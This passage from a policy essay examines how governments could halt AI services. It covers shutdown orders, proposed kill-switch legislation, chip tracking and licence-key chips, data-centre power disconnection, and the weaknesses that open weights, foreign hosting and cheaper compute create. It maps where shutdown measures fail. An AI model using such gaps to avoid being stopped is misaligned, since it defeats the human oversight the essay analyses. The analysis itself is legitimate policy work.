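**Abuse.** CEPA objects that the June order used a tool meant for foreign adversaries against a domestic company that was already fighting the government in court. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials can now shut down a model whenever someone reports a vulnerability, since all software has vulnerabilities. The Kill Switch Act has more safeguards than the June letter, because the secretary would have to consult two other officials and explain each order to Congress, but the official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal.

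Officials may have to act before they know how serious an incident is. Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 million a day and would prevent half of the $1 billion in damage from a real incident. A one-day shutdown would then be worthwhile if the chance of a real incident was above 10% (50 / 500). A five-day shutdown would need a chance above 50%, and a ten-day shutdown would cost as much as it could save. Under these invented figures, officials could reasonably act quickly on weak evidence, but they would need better evidence to keep the service offline. An automatic expiry date on the shutdown order would force them to look for that evidence.

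A hospital or power company may rely on the AI model that the government wants to stop. The Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version would not help if a fault affected the whole product line. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

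**Foreign users.** An American shutdown order can cut off a service worldwide, but under the Kill Switch Act only the company could appeal. Foreign users and governments would have no say, even if the outage did most of its damage in their countries. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the June order had already worried developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

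Critics also doubt that a government order would help in an emergency. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. Hugging Face itself stopped the July intrusion before anyone knew where it came from. But the requirement to maintain a shutdown capability could help a company act quickly without an order.

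### Where a government could stop a running system

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. It usually depends on more than one company, so a halt at one point can leave other parts running. *The Law of Stop* identifies six places where a government could intervene:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there may leave |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Instructions it has already sent |
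| Connections to tools and other services | Organisation using the agent | The model and any other connections |
| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or its cloud provider | The model, which other customers can still use |
| The servers running the model | Developer | The agent's program and actions already under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Systems running on other chips |
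| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Systems at other sites |

None of these would undo what the agent had already done, such as sending a message or making a payment.

An order to the developer is usually enough to stop a chatbot that only answers questions. Fully stopping an agent may require several firms, possibly in different countries, to act together. The author found no law that requires firms to do this. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers organised a response voluntarily, and one participant later said that nobody could force the others to do anything.

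Legal responsibility may also fall on a company that can't carry out a shutdown order. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. The company that trained the underlying model may still be running it on its own servers, in which case the firm that modified the system would be responsible for corrective action without controlling the machines.

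*The Law of Stop* proposes that emergency legislation should let a government give orders directly to cloud providers and other infrastructure companies. Each order would name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other customers, expire after a short period and state the conditions for resuming. This would give officials other ways to stop the activity if the developer refused to act. The limits on each order would be important because the power would also let officials interrupt many more businesses.

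### When a model runs in a few known data centres

An AI service is easiest to shut down at its source when the developer keeps the model's weights private and runs the model in large data centres, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Officials can identify the company and the buildings, and if the developer refuses, a government with the necessary legal powers can turn to the cloud host or the police.

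In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could stop the development of advanced AI altogether. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Carrying out his plan would be harder than closing one service, but both depend on knowing where the computers are and whether they are running.

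Most of the world's AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres. A small number of factories also make almost all the advanced chips, so governments could track new chips fairly easily. Under Barnett's plan, they would:

1. Move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that they can monitor.
2. Track chip production so that new chips go only to those sites.
3. Prohibit training above a set amount of computing power and monitor the chips to enforce the limit.
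4. Restrict research that would make the limit ineffective.
5. Let other countries check that they are complying.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier paper by Barnett and two colleagues, also argues that governments would need to prepare these measures before they could carry out a coordinated halt. Without records of where the chips are, officials in an emergency would first have to find them.

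Monitoring what a chip is doing is harder than finding it. Ideally, officials could tell whether a company is training a new model or running an existing one without seeing its secrets. Barnett draws on existing work on this problem, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. If governments don't trust the monitoring, he suggests the cruder option of switching off or physically disconnecting the chips and letting inspectors confirm that they have no power.

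Switching off a whole data centre would be good evidence that the chips there were idle, but it would also stop everything else they do. A government trying to close one chatbot would probably prefer to leave a shared data centre running and have the host remove the chatbot's access. Switching off the whole site makes more sense if officials don't trust the operator or can't tell which machines are running the model.

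Another proposal would build the control into the chips. Each chip would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its licence key. The government could then stop a chip by declining to renew its key, even if the operator refused to cooperate. But this would work only for chips with the feature, and whoever controlled renewals would have a great deal of power over the companies that used the chips. A mistake could also disable computers that had nothing to do with the dangerous system.

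### Electricity and the Texas law

Cutting the electricity can stop almost any computer, and cryptocurrency mining bans show that power companies can act quickly against large sites. None of the AI laws discussed in *The Law of Stop* covers the power supply, but electricity law can give a utility the means to disconnect a data centre, as it does in Texas.

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, mainly to protect its grid from rapidly growing demand. The law applies to customers that draw at least 75 megawatts, such as large data centres. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when a severe shortage forces it to disconnect customers. The state's grid operator can also tell large customers to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators.

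The Texas law covers electricity shortages and doesn't appear to let officials disconnect a data centre because of the AI model it runs. The legislature could add that authority later, and the equipment to disconnect data centres would already be in place. Texas would still have to decide who could give the order and what evidence they would need, since a grid operator has no particular expertise in AI.

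Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre that has backup generators. These generators are useful in a shortage because they let the data centre keep working while households use the grid. To turn the computers off, the government has to stop the generators too, which probably means going through the operator or sending someone to the site.

A sudden power cut can also destroy the records that investigators need to work out what happened. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the model and its operating data, so a sudden cut would conflict with that aim. Officials would do better to have the operator save the records and shut the system down in an orderly way, and to cut the power only if the operator refuses or there is no time.

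Electricity use is most helpful for finding large sites. According to Barnett, training an advanced model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the chips would draw 14 to 140 megawatts in total. A utility would almost certainly notice such a customer, although sites at the lower end would fall below the Texas threshold.

Running a finished model can take far less power. A group of eight chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. That is enough to serve some users but far too little to replace a chatbot with millions of them. Power controls are therefore much better suited to closing a popular service than to ensuring that nobody can run the model.

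### Open-weight models, foreign hosting and cheaper hardware

An open-weight model has no single operator, because its developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A government can close the developer's own app, and it can prevent some new downloads by ordering a website to remove the files. But the developer can't switch off the copies other people already have. *The Law of Stop* finds that none of the surveyed laws is aimed at the sites that distribute models.

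A model is harder to shut down when more hosts offer it, because every host must comply. If each host has an independent 95% chance of obeying an order, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of hosts. This is 81% for four hosts but only 36% for 20. Real hosts don't decide independently, since they may share a lawyer or watch what happens to the first one that refuses. Even so, the model can remain available after most hosts comply.

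American law gives officials little power to stop AI models whose weights have been published. Export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, so a letter like the one that stopped Anthropic would be hard to use against an open-weight model. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a system and offer it to others as a service. It would not cover a developer that only published a model's weights, though it could cover a large company that sold access to that model. S.B. 1047's shutdown requirement would have applied only to copies under the developer's control.

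Deleting a closed model is also hard to verify. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. For this reason he thinks governments should prevent the training of the most dangerous models instead of relying on containing them afterwards. Officials would then have to recognise the danger before the model existed, which is hard because developers themselves often don't know what a model will be able to do.

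If a service runs abroad, a government usually has to rely on service blocking unless the host country helps. Cooperating countries could each act against the sites on their own territory. Barnett warns that this might fail if some governments refused to take part or kept chips in military data centres closed to foreign inspectors.

Cheaper hardware and better training methods will also reduce government capacity over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs N chips to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time until someone could train an equally capable model on n chips is:

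years = log(N / n) / log(r)

If the trend continues and training time stays the same, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need only eight after about 8.6 years at the slowest rate, or 2.3 years at the fastest. The range is too wide for a useful forecast, but even the slowest rate suggests that a limit based on today's large data centres would eventually stop working.

Barnett thinks governments could find chips that have spread to hidden sites, though with difficulty. He considers it almost impossible to reverse the release of a dangerous model or progress in training methods. He doesn't test these judgments against data, but the one about released models is hard to dispute because nobody can recall a file from every computer that holds it.

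He also lists society's growing dependence on AI, which could make governments reluctant to use the powers they have. A government might be able to shut down a chatbot fairly easily today, but find the same order too disruptive once hospitals, banks and its own ministries relied on the model every day. Backup systems would reduce the disruption, and a government could start requiring them on its own, without the international agreement needed for controls on chips.
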